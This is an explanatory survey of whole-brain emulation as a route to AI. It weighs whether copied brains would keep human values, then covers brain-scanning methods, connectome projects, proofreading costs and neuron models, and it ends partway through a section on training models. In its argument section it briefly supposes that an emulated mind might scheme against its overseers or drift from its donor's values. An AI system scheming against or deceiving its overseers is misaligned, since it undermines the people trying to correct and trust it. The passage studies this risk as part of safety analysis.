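# Whole-brain emulation as a route to human-level and superhuman AI, and what it would mean for controlling AI values

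## What whole-brain emulation is, and why it was proposed as a safer route to AI

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on hardware large enough to hold it. A good enough copy would have the person's memories and habits, continue to learn, and behave as that person would over long periods. The person scanned is called the donor, and the running copy, treated as a mind, is called an emulation. Much of the older literature uses the term "uploading" instead. The technology does not exist. Some computer models span the whole brain of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, but Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, judged that none was yet fully accurate biologically.

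Whole-brain emulation interested people who worry about advanced AI because a copied human would already have human values. Anyone who builds a very capable AI from scratch has to give it values somehow, and it is hard to define fairness or happiness so that a machine would apply them the way people mean them. The case for emulation as a safer route depends largely on whether the copy would in fact have human values, and whether it would keep them once somebody made it smarter than its donor.

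### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal down a longer fibre, the axon. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while the worm *C. elegans*, which is often studied in laboratories, has 302.

Most neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that run down the axon. A neuron fires a spike when its combined input pushes its voltage past a threshold.

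A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Synapses vary in strength, which is the size of the voltage change they cause in the receiving cell.

The connectome is the map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. It leaves out a good deal, such as which chemicals each synapse uses and how readily each neuron fires.

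Plasticity is the brain's capacity to change with use. Synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the spikes that have recently passed through them, and connections grow or disappear. The rules that govern these changes, called plasticity rules, make learning and memory possible. An emulation with the right wiring and activity but no plasticity rules might respond as the donor would for a while, but it could not learn.

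### Emulation, simulation and other kinds of AI

The field takes its main distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, usually known as the roadmap. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces the internal causal process that leads to them. Put formally, take a system whose state *x* changes with its input *I* by a rule *f*, and whose output *O* depends on the state:

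x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f* when the states of the two systems are matched one to one. This standard is too strict for a brain model, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a copy with a very slightly different starting state would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the donor might well have done.

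*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain, and so do more ambitious records. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a person could record less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits of their experiences and actions in a lifetime. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, and copying it also requires knowing which of some 10²² possible connections they belong to.

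Definitions of whole-brain emulation differ in what they require of a model. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Schons asks for a verified wiring diagram, neurons modelled in several compartments, the growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body, among other things. The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines the target as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. A working model of only some parts or functions of a brain is a partial emulation.

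Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with two other kinds of AI. De novo AI, which includes today's large language models, is designed or trained without copying a brain. Brain-derived AI, often called neuromorphic, borrows circuits or learning rules from brains without copying any person. Eth follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in ranking brain-derived AI as the most dangerous of the three, because it would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to steer toward chosen values, and would lack the compassion of a copied human. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety falls as a design gets more like a brain, then rises steeply once the likeness is close enough to include human values. The curve isn't based on data, but it explains why people in this debate worry more about an emulation effort that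 falls just short than about one that fails completely.

### The roadmap's bet

Speculation about replacing the brain's cells with artificial ones goes back at least to J. D. Bernal in 1929. The first popular book with a technical account was *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described software taking over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into something closer to an engineering plan after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

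The central assumption of whole-brain emulation is that one can copy a brain without understanding how the whole of it produces thought. This requires a database of the brain's parts, with all the relevant low-level detail, and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Whatever the brain does as a whole should then follow, even if nobody can explain it. For example, if synchronised rhythms across the brain turn out to bind separate impressions into one concept, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms without anyone programming them in.

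In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) compare emulation to copying a house. Someone who knows no architecture and wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one than to design a new one. They contrast this with an analogy from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks it is much easier to learn aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747 than to upgrade a living bird until it can carry passengers. Both analogies can be right, since the first concerns copying and the second concerns improving. A plan to reach superhuman AI through emulation needs both steps.

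A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* attacks the bet more directly, calling emulation without understanding "totally impractical". The commenter points out that the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 game Pong in real time if it simulates the chip transistor by transistor. This objection is about computing power, and its strength depends on how much low-level detail an emulation has to copy. Ordinary emulators of old computers work well because they copy the contents of memory and the operations on it and ignore the electronics, but someone had to know that the electronics were safe to ignore. Sandberg and Bostrom concede part of the point, saying that copying a brain requires enough functional understanding to recognise which data matter and to test the result, though nothing like a theory of intelligence.

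Whole-brain emulation depends on scale separation, which means that small-scale activity affects the large scale only in aggregate, so a model can replace the details with a summary. Lasers and computers have this property, but turbulent fluids don't, so nobody can predict their large-scale behaviour without modelling the small scale. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale separation at any workable level. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which gives some reason for concern. It doesn't settle the matter, since a model could include every neuron and still ignore most of the chemistry inside them.

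### Three stages and a ladder of detail

The roadmap divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. In scanning, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and image all of it. With methods like today's, this destroys the brain. In translation, software traces the neurons through the images, finds the synapses, identifies the cell types and estimates the parameters the model needs. In simulation, a computer runs the model with a virtual or robotic body and an environment for it to act in. The body matters because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

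Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing the pipeline on small animals first. In one test, researchers would train an invertebrate, such as an insect or a snail, before scanning it, and then check whether the copy still shows the trained response. Mice, larger mammals and humans would follow.

The workshop used a scale of levels, introduced by one participant, John Fiala, to describe how much the model has to include. From the fourth level down, each level adds to what the one above contains.

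| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, with no neurons |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
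| 7 | Proteins and gene expression |
| 8–9 | The states of protein complexes and where they sit in the cell |
| 10 | Individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

The coarser, lower-numbered levels require the modeller to understand more, because each component does something more complicated, while the finer levels require more data and computing power, which may become impossible to supply. In an informal poll, workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6, though two hoped a coarser level would be enough and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought nothing coarser than level 4 would capture what makes one brain different from another. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, so the poll result was a guess by a small group of informed people. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary biological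 details as a central unresolved question.

### The argument from inherited values

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave several reasons why emulation might be safer than other AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists three: people understand better how human minds perform, emulations would inherit human values, and the takeoff to superhuman ability might be slower. Bostrom had doubts about each. Later writing relies mostly on the second reason, including proposals to have emulated researchers work on AI safety. On such proposals, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggests that a copied human might come with a better guarantee than a language model. The argument has four premises.

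1. Humans, or at least some humans who might become donors, have tolerable values.
2. The brain carries those values.
3. A faithful copy of the brain keeps them.
4. It is possible to make a faithful copy more capable without losing them.

If all four hold, it is possible to build an AI that is more capable than any human and has tolerable values that nobody had to specify.

*3. Uploading*, a post in a series on AI and ethics, bluntly rejects the first premise, arguing that emulations are not aligned to humans because humans are not aligned to each other. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that a copy would inherit aggression and the desire for power, but also that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives to be an improvement. That is the right standard, and it makes the premise easier to defend. Eth proposes choosing donors for their ethics, then screening the copies with the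 ordinary tools of psychology and psychiatry. The section on choosing, testing and governing emulated people examines whether anyone could do this reliably, and the section on whether human values would survive enhancement also considers whether those values would be enough.

Evidence for the second premise comes from brain damage, drugs and psychopathy, which are covered in a separate section. However, the commenter who raised the Pong example locates innate human drives, including compassion, in a few thousand specialised groups of neurons that are quite different from the fairly uniform learning machinery of the cortex. If that is right, somebody could damage or leave out the circuits behind moral motivation while keeping the intelligence intact. The section on capable minds without a conscience discusses this possibility.

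The third premise depends almost entirely on the word "faithful". In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom accepted that a sufficiently exact copy would retain all the donor's beliefs, desires and personality, but thought a cruder process would probably come first and yield "a distorted human-ish mind". A copy may well need more fidelity to preserve someone's values than to do a job, and the market would pay for one that can do the job. Eth is less worried because brains tolerate small disturbances, but that tolerance is no evidence about which errors a scanner or a modeller would make. The sections on scanning and modelling cover how close a copy could get.

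The fourth premise looks strongest for the simplest enhancement, speed. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a faster digital copy of a person as proof that a more capable agent can want nearly what a less capable one wants, though it allows that a copy might scheme against an original who mistreated it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relays the worry that a copy may be less moral than its donor simply because its environment and abilities are so different. Changes to the mind itself are riskier, because people's long experience of ordinary humans is a poor guide to altered ones. Eth answers that emulations would take care because they would not want to turn into agents they disapprove of. That helps against changes they can foresee, but less against value drift, in which a mind comes to care about different things without having chosen to. The sections on running an emulation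 and on making it smarter describe these changes, and the section on whether human values would survive enhancement tests the premise.

The two sections on other AI cover two problems, either of which could defeat the plan even if all four premises were true. Partial emulations might contribute to brain-derived AI before a full emulation is finished, and a full emulation might arrive too late to matter.

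### Consciousness and personal identity

An emulation that behaves like its donor is not necessarily conscious or the same person as the donor. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that a working emulation is sure to be conscious only under functionalism, roughly the view that a mind consists in what a system does rather than what it is made of. Even a conscious emulation might not be the donor in the way that someone is the same person from one second to the next.

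We can consider the question of control without first settling whether emulations are conscious or preserve personal identity. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a population of emulations working to protect people from dangerous AI would be useful even if the emulations lacked consciousness or were different individuals from the originals. Likewise, a copy that schemes is a threat whether or not it feels resentment. Sandberg and Bostrom also find that no strong metaphysical assumption is needed for an emulation to fill a particular person's social role, up to passing for that person among acquaintances.

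If emulations can suffer, copying, testing, pausing or deleting them may wrong them, and several proposed safety measures consist of those acts.

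## Scanning a brain and mapping its connections

A brain emulation can only be as accurate as the scan it is built from, and the scan has to resolve very small structures. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap at a synapse is even narrower. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually want voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan, to be 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 10 nanometres, a scan of one cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

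### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels at the time of death, which locks proteins and membranes in place before they decay. They then remove the brain and cut it into slabs, usually about a millimetre thick. Clean cuts are harder to make in bigger brains, so a technique that works well on mice would be difficult to use on a human brain.

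The next step depends on the microscope. For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal to make membranes visible. Some instruments then fire electrons through sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Others scan the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and scan the fresh surface. For expansion microscopy, technicians form a gel inside the tissue, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and add water. The gel swells and stretches the tissue with it. A light microscope blurs together structures less than about 250 nanometres apart, but after a 16-fold expansion, structures that began 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough to distinguish.

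Both methods produce an enormous stack of images. Software aligns neighbouring images (registration), then groups the voxels that belong to the same cell (segmentation) and locates the synapses. People check the result, because a small error in a single image can cut an axon in two or attach it to a neighbour, and an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart.

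### Why the donor would not survive

Fixation kills the brain's cells, and later steps cut the brain into pieces. A scan that left the donor alive would need to capture the same detail through an intact skull, and every known method reaches a physical limit well before 10 nanometres. Electrons penetrate only very thin sections. Visible light scatters, so microscopes that show single cells in a living brain work only to a depth of about a millimetre. X-rays pass through thick tissue, but finer resolution needs a larger dose, and Zanichelli and colleagues list radiation damage as a limit even on dead samples. In magnetic resonance imaging, the signal from each voxel comes from the hydrogen atoms inside it. Shrinking a voxel from a tenth of a millimetre to 10 nanometres across divides its volume, and therefore its signal, by 10¹².

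A living brain also moves with every heartbeat and changes during the scan, whereas researchers can image fixed tissue for as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider mapping a whole mammalian brain hard but physically possible, while they expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a living human brain.

None of this proves that a scan the donor could survive is impossible, but anyone planning around known physics has to assume the donor will be dead. If the team learns afterwards that it should have recorded some protein, it can't scan the brain again. Nor can anyone compare the copy's values with the living donor's, so they would have to rely on tests and records made while the donor was alive.

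### Electron microscopy against expansion microscopy

Electron microscopy has produced all the complete connectomes so far. Its images are also very sharp. The instruments compared in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) have voxels about 4 nanometres wide, though 33 to 45 nanometres deep.

An electron micrograph shows the size and shape of a synapse but very little about which receptors it has. These proteins respond to neurotransmitters and largely determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell and how long the effect lasts. Many drugs that alter mood or social behaviour act on particular receptors, so a scan that does not identify them may lose some of what makes up a person's character.

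Expansion microscopy can fill in part of this, because technicians can wash fluorescent antibodies through the swollen tissue to mark chosen proteins. The leading demonstration is LICONN, published by Tavakoli and colleagues in 2025. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it resolved about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth in mouse tissue, and its developers traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. In the same samples, the developers marked proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, as well as a protein found at gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopy tends to miss.

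That is still only a handful of proteins. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), warns that modellers may need hundreds of molecular labels, and each extra round of staining and imaging adds time. The gels can also tear or expand unevenly as they swell. Collins and colleagues calculate that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be over 3.5 metres long. It would have to be imaged in pieces, and they knew of no good way to cut the tissue before or after expansion.

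X-ray microscopy might eventually be faster than both. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration that uses X-rays from particle accelerators, has reached a scanning speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years. But it aims for a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. Expanding the tissue first might solve that, though so far the X-ray images in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) show cell bodies but not the fibres between them.

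### How long a human brain would take

Estimates for the human brain mostly scale up from the mouse, whose brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the effective rate at 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included. At the upper rate,

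5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 years

for one microscope, or four years for twenty. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, which makes about 190,000 microscope-years.

The four-year mouse scan is a calculation, though people sometimes repeat it as though it had happened. No mouse connectome exists. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, similarly estimated that the scan would take twenty electron microscopes about five years. The human figure is near the optimistic end of the range of estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues cite another estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. Collins and colleagues get between 333,000 and 3.6 million microscope-years from the measured or projected speeds of three other systems.

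Expansion microscopy is slower at present. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue. At that rate, one microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. However, LICONN used an ordinary laboratory microscope, and better optics could make imaging much faster.

The imaging time needed is uncertain. One estimate is 16,000 microscope-years, which assumes optics 56 times faster, like those of ExA-SPIM, a microscope that the Allen Institute built for large expanded samples. Collins and colleagues leave ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because it is too coarse. Even with 24-fold expansion, its voxels would correspond to about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres of original tissue. The 16,000 figure therefore assumes a microscope that nobody has built, with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution.

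Collins and colleagues' own estimates, which pair existing fast microscopes with existing expansion methods, range from 11,000 to 545,000 microscope-years. The lowest estimate is for a system that images the top layer of a gel, dissolves it with ultraviolet light and then images the next layer. Its developers expanded their tissue only 2-fold and could not reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough, which is plausible but untested.

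The cost varies even more than the time. Finishing in ten years by electron microscopy would take about 19,000 machines. At $4 million each, the price Collins and colleagues give for a 61-beam model, they would cost $76 billion, excluding staff and maintenance. The dissolving-gel system would need about 1,100 microscopes at $300,000 each, or about $340 million. Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, even if software takes over nearly all the proofreading. Whether to fund human scanning therefore depends heavily on whether expansion microscopy works at scale.

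Storage is a smaller problem. Raw images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a sizeable share of the roughly 16 zettabytes of storage that existed worldwide in 2025. But compression methods already shrink such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. At that ratio, the total would be around 20 exabytes, and the largest data centres hold several exabytes each.

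### What researchers have mapped

| Brain or sample | Published | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | Complete |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | October 2024 | 139,255 | Complete |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | More than 166,000 | Complete |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | April 2025 | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons by 2025 |
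| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 | 104 neurons in the first release |

The worm map took 16 years, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. Sydney Brenner, John White and their colleagues traced the neurons by hand and combined images from several worms, which worked because one worm's wiring is much like another's. Human brains vary far more, so combining scans from several people would not produce a copy of a particular donor. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will probably have to pool data from many individuals. A generic emulation would do little for a plan that depends on choosing a donor of good character.

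The FlyWire consortium's map of the female fly's brain includes more than 50 million synapses, and researchers have since built working models based on it. The male map adds the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can now trace a pathway from the eye to the neurons that move the body. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* that most neurons are the same in both sexes. A minority exist in only one sex or connect to different partners in each, and some of the male-only neurons play a part in courtship. This is modest evidence that a wiring diagram captures some of an animal's drives, but because it concerns differences between the sexes, it is little evidence about whether a scan would capture a person's learned values.

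In mammals, the maps cover only fragments of the brain. The MICrONS Consortium (2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*) recorded about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse as it watched films, then mapped the same piece of brain in a reconstruction containing half a billion synapses. Having activity and wiring from the same animal is especially useful for building models. A similar project has recorded and scanned a larval zebrafish, and Schons expected its full connectome in 2026.

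A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommended aiming for a complete mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, a target that assumes much better methods. The New York Times (2025) reported that current methods would take decades or centuries.

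The human sample came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It took 326 days to image and is less than a millionth of a brain.

### Correcting the errors

A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons together. *Autoproof* (2025) describes how proofreaders usually fix these errors. They first separate false merges, then check pairs of fragments that the software was unsure about joining, and also link orphaned fragments. They aim for a chosen level of completeness because checking an entire large dataset isn't practical.

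According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, 287 researchers and many volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting the map of the female fly's brain. That is about half an hour per neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled, so they take longer. Reviewers of the human sample spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. Pyramidal cells in the mouse cortex are among the hardest to trace, and correcting just the local branches of one takes about 40 hours. At $10 an hour, that costs $400 per cell, and Schons puts the typical price for rodents nearer $1,000.

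In 2023 estimates, manual proofreading made up most of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Wellcome estimated that it would take about 100,000 person-years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for imaging. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit working on cheaper methods, says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost, but the lower estimate in its own breakdown gives only about 86%.

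AI has already made those estimates look too high. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a system that generates many ways of assembling neuron fragments and uses a second model to check whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. On good mouse data, it made proofreading up to 84 times as fast. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others still need to confirm this on different datasets.

Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, that would cost around $75 million, or roughly a dollar per neuron. A human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion, or about two dollars per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for a billion dollars requires a total cost, including imaging, of one cent per neuron. So an 84-fold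 improvement is probably enough for a mouse brain, but a human brain needs almost fully automated proofreading.

Schons reports that many experts expect software to solve proofreading soon, and AI has improved quickly since PATHFINDER appeared. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests general-purpose large language models on the task by showing them pictures of two neuron fragments and asking whether they belong together, using past corrections by human proofreaders as the answer key. Faster software would leave the main constraint as the physical work of fixing, cutting, staining and imaging tissue, which takes time however good the AI is.

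E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method uses viruses to deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. Software could then match two pieces of an axon even if the section between them were missing. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. A human brain has far more neurons than that, so barcodes would repeat. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a cell they connect to, though their positions would help to tell many of them apart.

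Getting the genes into the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. Neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human donor would need gene therapy across the whole brain before the scan. Any effect of the treatment on the donor's mind would carry over into the copy.

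## Turning the map into a working model

To run a connectome on a computer, a modeller also needs a rule for how each neuron responds to its input, the numbers that go into the rule, and the brain's starting electrical and chemical state. The map leaves out most of this. For example, the worm *C. elegans* uses tyramine, a chemical similar to adrenaline, to switch its brain between patterns of activity. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* (2026) reports that a worm without tyramine gets stuck in reverse or fails to turn. A list of connections doesn't show how much tyramine is present at a given moment.

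### A simple model neuron

The simplest model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up incoming signals, steadily loses charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled a fly's brain with these equations for each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

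dg/dt = −g / τ

g → g + w, whenever an upstream neuron fires

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, and V_rest is the voltage it returns to without input, −52 millivolts (mV). The variable *g* is the input still acting on the neuron, also in millivolts. The constant *T*, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. If *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, and its voltage returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The weight *w* is the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by 0.275 mV, with a minus sign if the upstream neuron is inhibitory.

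Suppose one neuron excites another through 100 synapses. A single spike raises *g* by 27.5 mV, but *g* fades faster than the voltage responds, so the voltage rises by only 4.3 mV. The receiving neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. If a second spike arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, their effects add up and the neuron fires about 3 milliseconds later. A single spike would be enough only if the connection had at least 162 synapses.

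### Adding ion channels and branches

The integrate-and-fire model has a threshold because the modeller put one there. In a conductance-based model, spikes come from the ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. The standard form dates from work by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley in 1952:

C dv/dt = I − Σ g_k (v − E_k)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge and *I* is the incoming current. Each type of channel, *k*, pulls the voltage toward its own level, E_k, with a strength, g_k, that changes with the voltage. These models can reproduce bursts, gradual fatigue and the effects of drugs that block a particular channel. However, the modeller has to know how many channels of each type a cell has, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

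A multi-compartment model divides each neuron into segments with their own voltages. A signal that arrives far out on a dendrite reaches the cell body later and weaker than one that arrives close to the cell body, and two signals on the same branch can reinforce each other. The integrate-and-fire model treats the cell as a point, so it misses both effects.

A detailed model still has to be tested for accuracy. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* describes a model with 6,702 synapses and all 302 of the worm's neurons, each divided into several compartments. Its developers counted a behaviour as performed if most of the neurons associated with it became strongly active. The volunteer project OpenWorm sets a harder test for its own conductance-based model. Its *DD002* (2026) requires the simulated worm's movements to be within 15% of laboratory measurements.

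### How synapses change

Everything so far describes a brain with fixed connections. To learn, a model also needs plasticity rules. The best-known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. If Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike, the change in the synapse's strength is

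Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the change shrinks as the gap between spikes grows. With A₊ at 1% and τ₊ at 20 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond gap strengthens the synapse by 0.6%, while a 60-millisecond gap strengthens it by 0.05%.

Researchers worked out rules like this by delivering regular, artificial patterns of spikes, often to slices of brain tissue. Nobody knows how well the rules hold for the irregular activity of a brain in use. The formula also has no terms for stress, sleep, hormones or genes, all of which affect what people learn and remember. Researchers generally understand slow processes less well than fast ones.

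| Timescale | What changes | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Good: researchers have tested the equations against recordings for decades |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or tire with use | Fairly good: simple models match laboratory data |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken for longer | Partial: the rules fit artificial stimulation |
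| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear, and memories settle | Poor: the changes depend on gene activity and newly made proteins |

A model without lasting plasticity is a frozen emulation, and it might respond plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Most existing brain models are frozen, and most estimates of what a human emulation would need assume a frozen one.

Scanning can't reveal the missing rules for how synapses change, because that requires at least two images of the same synapse, and the scan destroys the brain. Comparing two animals doesn't solve the problem, because their brains differed before the experiment began, so a difference between their synapses might have nothing to do with what either animal learned. Microscopes can follow some synapses near the surface of a living brain, but they show less detail than a scan of dead tissue and miss most of the chemistry.

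Researchers could instead grow very large numbers of neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and fix them at different times. Each neuron would still give only one result, but enough results might reveal the rule. At $100 per neuron, a million measurements would cost $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows how many neurons it would take, or whether a neuron in a dish changes as it would in a brain.

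Simulating the chemistry from the molecules up would avoid destroying anything, but it is very slow. In 2025, a simulation of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump that receives a synapse, took around 2,400 processor-core-hours to cover ten seconds. At that rate, simulating an hour would take about 860,000 core-hours.

If people differ mainly in their wiring and share most of their plasticity rules, researchers might have to work out those rules only once. They could then apply them to every donor, though they would still have to adjust for genetic differences in the proteins that carry out plasticity.

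### A model of the whole fly brain

Shiu and colleagues tested how well a model based on wiring could work without any of this. They took 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of the female fly's brain, used software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits, and gave every neuron the same constants. They fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which they set to 0.275 mV so that a realistic sugar signal would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed.

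They then switched on neurons in the model and checked the results against real flies, whose neurons they could switch on with light. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 of them would make MN9 fire, and 10 of those did make flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no effect, four also made flies extend it. The model was right about 95% of all 106 types, but guessing "no effect" every time would have been right about 87%, because most types do nothing to the proboscis.

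Of the 164 predictions Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right, or 84% without the 106-type test. They also randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. With the real wiring, a sugar signal strongly activated MN9 in every run, but with shuffled wiring it did so in only one run of 100. This is good evidence that the fly's actual connections produced the result.

The model also predicted that a group of sensory neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, which surprised taste researchers because earlier work had linked these neurons to an attraction to low levels of salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in real flies, the flies were less willing to feed on weak sugar but still fed on strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

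The model's failures also help us judge how much a map leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. That may be why the model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model was also wrong about Usnea, which appears to signal with neuropeptides, small proteins that can act at a distance from the synapse. The results depended heavily on assuming that the transmitter glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type test rose from 1% to 16%.

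Signals outside the synapses also make it harder to predict activity in the worm from its wiring. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons with light while recording activity across the worm's head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues cite worm research of this kind as evidence that anatomy alone does not predict the spread of activity well.

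Each run of the fly model covered one second, which is long enough to study a feeding reflex. But the model has no hunger, learning or memory, so these results can't show whether a map captures anything longer-lasting.

### Training a model to fill the gaps

When modellers can't measure a number, they usually estimate it by training the model. They run the model, measure how far its output is from a target, and adjust each unknown number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The target can be recorded brain activity, an animal's movements, or a task that the circuit is supposed to perform.

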